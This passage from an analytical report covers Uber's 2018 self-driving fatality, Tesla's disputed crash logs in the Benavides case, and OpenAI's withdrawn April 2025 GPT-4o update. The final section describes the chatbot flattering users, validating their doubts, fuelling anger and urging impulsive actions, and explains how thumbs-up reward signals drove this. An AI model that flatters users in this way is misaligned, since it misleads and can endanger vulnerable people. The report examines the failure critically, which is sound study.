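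Uber later ran the crash's sensor data through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company said the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and would have braked more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself on a case it had just worked to fix, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would have handled another unusual pedestrian.

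### The operator as the last safeguard

Uber had limited its own emergency braking and switched off Volvo's, so it was relying on Vasquez to intervene. Video shows that she looked down towards where she had put her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's log showed no interaction, and her streaming account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

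The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, Arizona's weak supervision, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced.

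The NTSB also treated inattention as something Uber should have planned for. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it improves, a problem called automation complacency. Vasquez had completed this loop 73 times in autonomous mode.

Until autumn 2017 each car carried two operators, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. Uber then installed a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person. The company described the change as an operational decision that let it increase the number of test vehicles. The NTSB found that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard.

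Uber kept far better records of the car than of its own supervision. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It kept a record only when a check found a violation, so it could not show how many checks it had made, and an outsider cannot tell whether the 18 were most of the offenders or a small fraction. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at video of Vasquez before the crash.

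Vasquez received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. According to the NTSB, Uber based it on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. None of these required checking whether she watched the road. Unlike the company in the multitask model, Uber could have measured the neglected task fairly easily with the cameras, but it seldom did.

The self-driving unit, called the Advanced Technologies Group, had more than 1,000 employees and a technical system-safety team, but no operational safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager and, the NTSB noted, lacked experience in safety management. The person responsible for keeping the test cars running therefore also had to judge the risk of running them. Arizona did not require an application to test with an operator on board, so Uber did not need outside approval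 for these tests.

### Deadlines and a warning, as the press reported them

Journalists relied heavily on anonymous sources and leaked documents for their accounts of Uber's commercial deadlines and of the warning a manager reportedly sent before the crash. The NTSB's findings do not cover either subject.

In March 2018 the New York Times reported that Uber was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per operator intervention. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, claimed an average of nearly 9,000 km (about 5,600 miles) per intervention in California, according to Autofile (2018), which relayed the Times's findings. The companies drove on different roads, so the comparison is rough. Autofile also described growing pressure on Uber to offer a driverless service by the end of the year.

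Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the self-driving unit before deciding that it mattered to the company's future, according to the Times article that Boing Boing (2018) quoted. The Arizona team saw his planned visit as a critical chance to show progress and wanted to give him a ride without human intervention. Business Insider reported that the ride was planned for April, the month after the crash.

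A target like this can distort testing, because a team can improve its score either by making better software or by intervening less. The NTSB reports a similar criticism of California's rule that companies publish how often their systems disengage: a developer could lower the number by letting the software keep driving in riskier situations. The NTSB's report contains no evidence that Uber did this. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a commentary on leaked accounts from insiders, links the software's failure to the pursuit of a comfortable ride. This is compatible with Uber's explanation about false alarms, since braking for imaginary obstacles is both unpleasant and dangerous.

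Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reported that the move to one operator per car helped Uber double the miles it could log with a given pair of drivers. A software engineer compared the extra work for the lone operator to watching a phone 10 to 15% of the time, and one safety driver emailed concerns to Eric Meyhofer, the head of the unit.

The best-documented warning came from Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit's testing operations. On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, he emailed Meyhofer and six other executives and lawyers to warn that the software was dangerous and that operators were poorly trained or kept their jobs despite repeated mistakes. The Information published the email in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash*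 (SiliconANGLE, 2018) quotes Miller as writing that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". He proposed, among other changes, putting a second person back in each car, according to *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (Leftlane News, 2018).

Miller's figure implies about 14 damaged cars in one month, while Uber gave the NTSB a list of 37 crashes and incidents over about 18 months. The list covered only cars in autonomous mode, and Miller may also have counted minor damage and damage during manual driving. Five days was too short to retrain 254 operators in Tempe, but Uber could have paused the tests or put two operators in each car within that time.

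### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put two operators in every car and limited each operator to four hours per shift in the driver's seat. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Staff now signed the phone policy individually, and any employee could report a concern and ask for testing to stop.

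The engineers removed the one-second delay, kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and allowed for jaywalking. They also moved Uber's radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking command would take priority, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Within nine months, they had fixed the incompatibility that had justified switching it off.

Uber moved operational safety and training into a safety department independent of the developers. It also began building a safety management system, a company-wide method of managing risk that is common in aviation. Such a system has four parts: a policy that assigns responsibilities, a procedure for assessing and controlling risks, continuing checks that the controls work, and training and communication. In May 2019 the NTSB found Uber's system "in its infancy", and Uber expected to need four or five years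 to complete it.

The NTSB thought the organisational changes might bring the most long-term benefit, but found that the new oversight of operators and the planned safety system only began to address the deficiencies. Its single recommendation to Uber was to finish the safety system. Business Insider interviewed ten current and former employees, some of whom worried that Uber had not fixed the internal problems behind its earlier practices, although a leaked staff survey showed that workers felt good about the safety of the cars.

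Uber's earlier testing had also been more demanding, with less supervision. One person had driven an 11-mile route at up to 45 mph, while the new rules assigned two people to a one-mile loop at 25 mph.

### Who bore the legal consequences

Prosecutors did not criminally charge Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family (Streetsblog USA, 2019). They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide (techyes, *Uber self driving crash fatal arizona update*). In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

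Vasquez had broken a clear rule, and a prosecution may persuade other operators to put their phones away. But she had no say over the number of operators, the braking design or how often anyone reviewed the video. The managers who decided these things gained extra test miles immediately, while Vasquez received the criminal penalty. Prosecuting the operator does little to correct this mismatch, which is a harsher version of the split between a team's costs and the company's.

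Although Uber was not charged, Arizona suspended its permission to test, and Uber closed its Tempe site and lost nine months of road testing. These losses probably did more than the criminal law to change its behaviour, but they came only after a death. Charging the company might have given managers a stronger reason to act on warnings, but it might also have made Uber less willing to share its data. To limit that problem, US law bars NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

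### The unit's end and oversight in 2026

In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, several years before it had expected to finish the safety management system, so nobody can say whether the completed system would have withstood the pressure of a new deadline. By April 2025, Uber was offering self-driving rides in Austin through Waymo (Jones, 2025, *Uber CEO*).

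In 2019 the NTSB asked the federal road-safety regulator to require developers to submit safety assessments for road testing, and asked the regulator to evaluate them. By then only 16 developers had submitted one voluntarily, though 62 held testing permits in California. Pennsylvania's permits were also voluntary, but all six companies testing there had obtained one, partly because it served as a stamp of approval. The state had asked each company for more information before granting the permit. In 2026 states still decide who may test on their roads, and the federal regulator has required crash reports since 2021. Those reports come only after a crash, so where a state asks for little in advance, the company's own pre-release checks remain the main safeguard before a test car goes on public roads.

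## Tesla's crash data and the Benavides trial

Uber gave investigators its logs after the Tempe crash, but a company can have a reason to be less open, because logs that help engineers find a fault can also help plaintiffs prove it in court. In a lawsuit over a 2019 crash in Florida, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have a key set of data, although the data had been on its servers since the night of the crash. A judge found this negligent but not deliberate.

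### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. The car's Autopilot combined automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to the vehicle ahead. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

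The two sides agreed on most of the facts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that road, and McGee had overridden it by pressing the accelerator. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no warning about them and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact, giving only a visual alert. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic emergency brakes.

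Tesla also had records of 23 "strikeouts" that McGee had received for inattention in three months of earlier driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot. The manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on this two-lane rural road. An engineer could have learned from the strikeout log that the penalty was easy to get around. The same log gave the plaintiffs evidence that Tesla had recorded the misuse and done little to stop it.

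### Where the data went

After a serious crash, the car's Autopilot computer packs its data into a file that Tesla calls a snapshot. Tesla can use the snapshot to make an annotated video of what the car detected and planned to do. According to the court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the car usually compresses the snapshot and transmits it to Tesla. Tesla's system then unpacks it, spreads the files across its servers, and indexes them under one ID for the car's computer and another for the trip.

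McGee's car immediately sent its snapshot to Tesla, according to *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by the Washington Post reporters Thadani and Siddiqui. Tesla's system confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. A file marked this way can often be recovered until something overwrites it.

About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's Autopilot computer and its media unit to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto the investigator's thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data on the day of the visit.

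Benavides's sister sued in 2021, and Angulo sued the following year. When the plaintiffs asked for the crash data in May 2023, Tesla found video from the forward-facing cameras and some diagnostic logs. It said it could not find a snapshot under either ID and had concluded that the car never sent one. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla said again that it had nothing more to hand over.

That summer the plaintiffs got both units back from the highway patrol. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what was on it. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, objected because a software update might overwrite the file. The two sides eventually let him work on an exact copy of the computer's contents. In October 2024, in a Starbucks near Miami airport, he found the missing data within minutes and confirmed that Tesla had received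 the snapshot. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, testified about the data for the plaintiffs at trial, while greentheonly did not appear.

Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Tesla told the court that it had searched diligently and had no reason to try the consultant's "unconventional and untested" recovery methods. The plaintiffs alleged a cover-up. A software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the copy in its central database. That testimony is hard to reconcile with Tesla's admission that the data had been on its servers all along, unless the deletion was incomplete.

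The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to penalize Tesla by declaring them the winners without a trial, or at least by ruling that the car was defective. Courts normally impose penalties that severe only when a party has acted in bad faith and harmed the other side's case, and no lesser penalty would be enough. In April 2025 Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had meant to withhold or destroy anything, and noted that the plaintiffs had the data well before trial. She ordered Tesla to reimburse them for the cost of obtaining and testing the data.

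### What the recovered data showed

Both sides said that the data helped them. Smith told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden it, because it proved that McGee had time to react. The plaintiffs pointed out that the annotated video showed the car planning a path straight through the Tahoe. The distances in evidence translate into these times at 62 mph:

| What could be seen or detected | Distance before impact | Time left |
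|---|---|---|
| The junction, by a driver watching the road | At least 1,000 feet | 11 seconds |
| The Tahoe, by radar, according to the plaintiffs | Over 350 feet | 3.8 seconds |
| A vehicle, in the annotated video | About 170 feet | 1.9 seconds |
| A pedestrian, in the annotated video | About 116 feet | 1.3 seconds |

By a rough calculation, a car braking hard from 62 mph needs 160 to 180 feet to stop on a dry road. Even instant full braking at 170 feet might only have softened the impact, whereas a driver who took a second and a half to respond to an alarm at 350 feet could probably still have stopped. The radar log therefore mattered at least as much as the video. But it did not establish what the car should have done, and Moore had never conclusively said that the emergency brakes should have activated.

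### The verdict and the appeal

The plaintiffs criticised three features of the design: Autopilot worked on roads it was not meant for, it measured attention by the driver's hands on the wheel, and the emergency brakes did not respond to obstacles outside the lane. Tesla replied in its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented it. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, and in the last 75 seconds the car had given him one audible and four visual warnings.

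On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had settled separately. Fortune (2025) reports that before the trial Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of the $243 million the jury awarded against Tesla.

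Nobody can say how much of the $200 million was a response to the missing data. Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed Tesla knew about the defects. Mary Cummings, one of their experts, told the press she thought the jury saw the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up. Cummings was not on the jury, and Tesla quoted her to support its motion for a new trial.

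Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and said that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was pending in July 2026, when Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The states want the court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would cut the total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups also filed a brief asking the court to throw the verdict out.

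### The federal crash-reporting order

A company can lose a lawsuit because of its logs, but it can also get into trouble with a regulator for not reporting crashes. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, served an order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). The order requires them to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance, including those in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. A rule covering only systems still running at impact would have missed McGee's crash.

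NHTSA relaxed the order from 16 June 2025, after speculation early that year that the new administration would repeal it. Companies now have five days instead of one to file their most urgent reports, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). They no longer have to report a crash that another company has already reported (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025), and some crashes of automated vehicles with under $1,000 of damage are now exempt (Automotive Service Association, 2025). The longer deadline probably does the public little harm. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, made the more serious complaint that the changes did not meaningfully address underreporting.

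Outsiders can use the reports to spot a cluster of similar crashes, but not to rank companies by safety, because the order doesn't require companies to report mileage. Judged by crash counts alone, a company with 50 crashes over 100 million miles would look worse than one with 10 crashes over 5 million miles, even though the second company's crash rate is four times as high. NHTSA has said it will consider requiring companies to report fleet sizes and miles driven as part of a planned rule, according to Mondaq, a legal news site.

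Mileage figures alone would not make companies' crash counts comparable, because a company has to report a crash only once it learns of it. Tesla's cars upload crash data automatically, whereas a carmaker without such uploads may learn of a crash only if a customer complains or sues. The company with better records will tend to report more crashes and look more dangerous. Its reports can also be used against it in court. At the Benavides trial, the plaintiffs cited dozens of earlier crashes that Tesla had reported to NHTSA, and Judge Bloom let the jury hear about such crashes as evidence of what Tesla knew, though not as proof of a defect.

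### Logs that clear a company

A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 shows why a carmaker might want detailed logs. A Tesla Model 3 left a residential street and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. That month, Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* (2026) compared the case to Benavides because both cars had driven straight off the road into a large, visible object.

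The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), found from the car's data that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car was going more than 70 mph when it crashed. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. Tesla had published its own account of the data four days after the crash, according to Covering Katy, a local news site. In the Benavides case, five and a half years passed before the plaintiffs had the snapshot. Two cases prove little about a company's habits, and Tesla says it would have welcomed the Benavides data sooner. But any company that controls its own logs can choose to publish the ones that help it quickly.

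Courts can sanction companies for withholding test records. In October 2025 a Florida state judge found that Tesla had deliberately disregarded two orders to produce such records in a lawsuit over another fatal crash, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Tesla handed over 123,000 pages in July 2025, nearly two years after the first order. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that the judge called the format "virtually useless to the plaintiffs". Electrek wrongly attributes this ruling to the Benavides judge, who found no wilful misconduct.

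### When keeping records pays

A carmaker has to decide what its cars will record before it knows who will be at fault in a crash. Suppose a company expects 100 lawsuits. In 80 of them, the logs would show that the driver was to blame and save the company $2 million each. In the other 20, they would reveal a fault in the car and cost it an extra $5 million each. Logging would save $160 million and cost $100 million, so the company should record everything, even without counting what its engineers would learn from the data. If the logs were damaging in 40 cases instead of 20, the lawsuits alone would give it a reason to record less.

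The temptation to lose a log is greater after a crash, once someone has seen what it contains. The company would save $5 million by losing a damaging one. If it gets caught one time in five, the penalty has to exceed $25 million before keeping the log pays. The log's value to engineers gives the company little reason to keep it, because they can study it before the company loses it. Bloom ordered Tesla to repay the other side's costs for its negligence, but such costs would rarely reach $25 million. An angry jury might award that much, but no company can predict that, and the Eleventh Circuit may yet limit what juries can award.

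A company's chance of getting caught depends heavily on whether a copy of the data exists outside its control. The Benavides plaintiffs succeeded because the highway patrol had kept the car's computer for five years. The safety expert Philip Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), advises anyone who has a serious Tesla crash to make sure nobody touches the computer, because a memory card inside can hold data going back to the day of purchase. Outsiders may be losing the ability to recover this data. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla was tightening access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. If outsiders can recover only one lost log in 20, the penalty in the example has to rise from $25 million to $100 million.

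Penalties for losing evidence also don't apply to data that a company never recorded. A carmaker that expects its logs to hurt it more often than they help could design cars that store less, and no court could order it to produce data that never existed. Only a rule requiring products to record specific data, like the logging duties in some AI laws, removes that choice.

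## The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT. The company had plenty of data before the release, and most of it was favourable. But the update made ChatGPT flatter users so heavily that OpenAI began a full withdrawal three days after completing the release.

A chatbot is sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. A Stanford paper quoted in Fortune (2025) says such models "sacrifice truthfulness for user agreement". OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides complimenting users, the updated April model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Fortune pointed out at the time that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, already prohibited this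 behaviour.

OpenAI published its account on 2 May 2025, a week after the launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds much of what happened inside the company. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on how clear the internal warning was.

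### Which tests could stop a launch

The update changed GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT users got by default. OpenAI had made five major updates to it in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks. Each candidate went through several checks:

| Check | What it covered | Power over the launch | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, run on fixed sets of prompts | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Informed the decision | Generally good |
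| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Blocking | Among the best few candidates |
| Hallucination and deception tests | Invented or misleading answers | Mostly tracked | Not reported |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt in conversation | Informed the decision | Slightly off, according to some testers |
| Small A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Informed the decision | Users liked it |

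The blocking tests dealt mostly with the danger from users who wanted something harmful. Nothing in the release process tested for sycophantic replies, which hurt people who ask innocent questions and enjoy the answers. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but it had not yet made their work part of the process. The obstacle was not technical, since Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

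An outsider could not have spotted the gap from what OpenAI published about the update. The company described its safety tests in system cards for big launches, and it later conceded that the release notes for this update contained too little information.

### How user ratings produced flattery

OpenAI refines its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the training software scores them using several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that this signal and the other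 changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. One user mockingly asked the new model whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. Suppose a candid reply to that question scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. Let u be the share of the total weight that goes to user ratings. The scores are then:

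candid: 0.8(1 − u) + 0.4u = 0.8 − 0.4u

flattering: 0.5(1 − u) + 0.9u = 0.5 + 0.4u

Training favours the flattering reply once u passes 37.5%. Suppose u starts at 10% and engineers are considering two changes that would each raise it by 15 points. Either change alone brings u to 25%, so training still favours the candid reply, but both together bring it to 40%, which is above the threshold. This fits OpenAI's early assessment that changes which had each looked beneficial may have made the model sycophantic when combined. The company tested the combined model, but not for sycophancy.

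Another change concerned memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI had relied on users' preferences before April. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes an internal shift towards user feedback that significantly raised the number of daily users. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. According to passages that the blogger ziyunli quotes from the same report, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions trained heavily on these choices did not improve much on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff warned that overusing this feedback could make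 the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on it because the model was popular.

### The decision to launch HH

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, told the Times that this was controversial because researchers asked why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure at the company.

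Engineers built many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said that it felt off because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and its praise was excessive.

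OpenAI had to decide whether its testers' subjective impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had scored well. It launched the update because trial users had liked it, and a week later called this "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Willison (2025) considered this the biggest mistake in the episode, since the company had trusted automated tests and the A/B test over people whose job was to catch what those tests missed.

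How serious the mistake was depends on what the testers had said. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. If OpenAI's account is complete, the company lacked a test and misjudged a vague complaint, but if the employees are right, some staff had identified the fault by name before the launch. Neither account names the person who approved HH, and a dated record of who did and what they had read would settle the question.

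The choice may have looked more reasonable at the time. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had objected to earlier versions that turned out to be fine. If they often did, another objection was weak evidence. But waiting would probably have done little harm. Users already had a working version, work on sycophancy tests had begun, and a rough test might have taken only a week or two to build.

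### Rollout and rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained right away. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst of the flattery. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

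The recovery was fast, and it supports the argument that some faults only appear in use. But about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed a great many of them to the update.

The rollback also left a milder form of the same fault in place, because OpenAI returned to GG, the update from late March. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Going back further would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding, which OpenAI wanted to keep.

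HH was the default model for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of the harm people reported through the spring and summer. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not establish that the chatbot caused the crises. In the best-known case, Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before HH existed, and took his own life in April. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025.

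### What a return visit can show

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful. This reasoning has some merit, since people can easily switch to another chatbot and will probably leave one that gives poor answers. A company that ignored return visits might raise its exam scores while the product got worse for ordinary users.

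But people also return to a product because it is pleasant or because they depend on it, and a count of visits does not show which reason applies. HH is a counterexample from OpenAI's data, because the company decided within days that it was a worse product although it brought people back more often. The Journal's report that heavy training on user preferences did little for science and reasoning is weaker evidence, because tests of those skills would not detect better help with a cover letter.

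An A/B test with randomly chosen groups is good at establishing cause, but it can compare the groups only on what the company measures. In April 2025 OpenAI measured ratings, preferences and usage. It was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so even a very long trial would not have revealed an increase in either.

Detecting rare harms also requires larger trials, though OpenAI had more than enough users. After August 2025, it estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version raised that share by a fifth, to 0.084%, a trial would need about 620,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. By the same standard, detecting a rise from 50% to 51% in the share of users who return each day would take about 39,000 in each group. The larger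 trial would include only about 0.25% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025.

Flattery may be especially hard to catch this way because each user judges only their own conversations. Someone may believe ChatGPT when it calls their business plan brilliant, until they learn that it says the same of everyone's. This could partly explain why trial users liked HH while so many people mocked it in public. The critics may also have been atypical, and most users may still have preferred HH when OpenAI withdrew it.

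OpenAI has not said how long the A/B test ran. In its first statement, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help if users tire of flattery. The company could, for example, keep 1% of users on the old version for three months, then compare the share of each group still using ChatGPT. But that comparison would miss the harm if people remain attached to a chatbot that is bad for them. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, according to Fortune (2026). Some said that newer models lacked its warmth. Their loyalty could reflect a real benefit or a dependence, and retention would look the same in either case.

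A better test would ask people how they are doing. OpenAI had already tried this with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, because lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. But if OpenAI gave different versions to two randomly chosen groups and ran the same survey on both, it could see whether the new version left people worse off. With a major update every ten weeks, a four-week trial would be possible, though it would noticeably delay releases.

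The study also produced a suggestion to encourage people in very long sessions to take a break, which would directly reduce engagement. In a passage of the Times article that the MIT Media Lab reproduces, the safety researchers said they weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI took up the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

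### The promises and the "Code Orange"

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. This would apply even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a rough measure or the testers' judgement. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, let volunteers try an "alpha" version first in some cases, and announce subtle updates with their known limitations.

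OpenAI's promise to block launches matters most, because under that rule the Model Behavior team's objection could have stopped HH. But OpenAI did not say who could block a launch or how strong an objection would have to be, so it is unclear whether the rule would actually prevent a release.

Later models behaved better. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI also began searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm. In GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, it reduced what TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* calls "teaser-style" phrasing. If these teasers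 kept people chatting, OpenAI gave up some engagement by reducing them.

The pressure to grow increased. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

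In December Altman raised OpenAI's urgency level from orange to red, the top of what Quartz describes as a three-colour scale. He told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of training data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Schechner and colleagues report that he thought the company had mitigated the worst effects of that approach. He also asked for improvements to speed and reliability, so the company could have gained users without flattery. The Decoder, relaying a report by The Information, describes signs that engagement metrics were taking precedence when OpenAI refined its models, and cites the multiple follow-up suggestions at the end of ChatGPT's replies as a visible result. OpenAI still missed its target of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals,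 WSJ Reports* (2026).

The Times does not report that anyone overrode a behaviour test to meet the growth target, which was not itself a release criterion. Unlike the promise to listen to testers, however, the target had a number and a deadline. If a tester says that the next popular candidate feels off, OpenAI's decision-makers will face much the same choice as in April 2025, and they could also have to explain a missed target if they hold the model back.

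Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI has kept its promise, because the public may never hear of a launch it blocked. A published sycophancy score would show that the company runs the test, but not that a bad score would stop a release. The best evidence would be an internal record of a candidate that won its A/B test but that OpenAI held back because of its behavior. The Times investigation, which covers the first six months after the promise, describes no such case.

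### What the lawsuits have added

By late 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits, and a California court had consolidated many of those filed in the state. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reported in July that the Raine family's case was heading for a jury trial.

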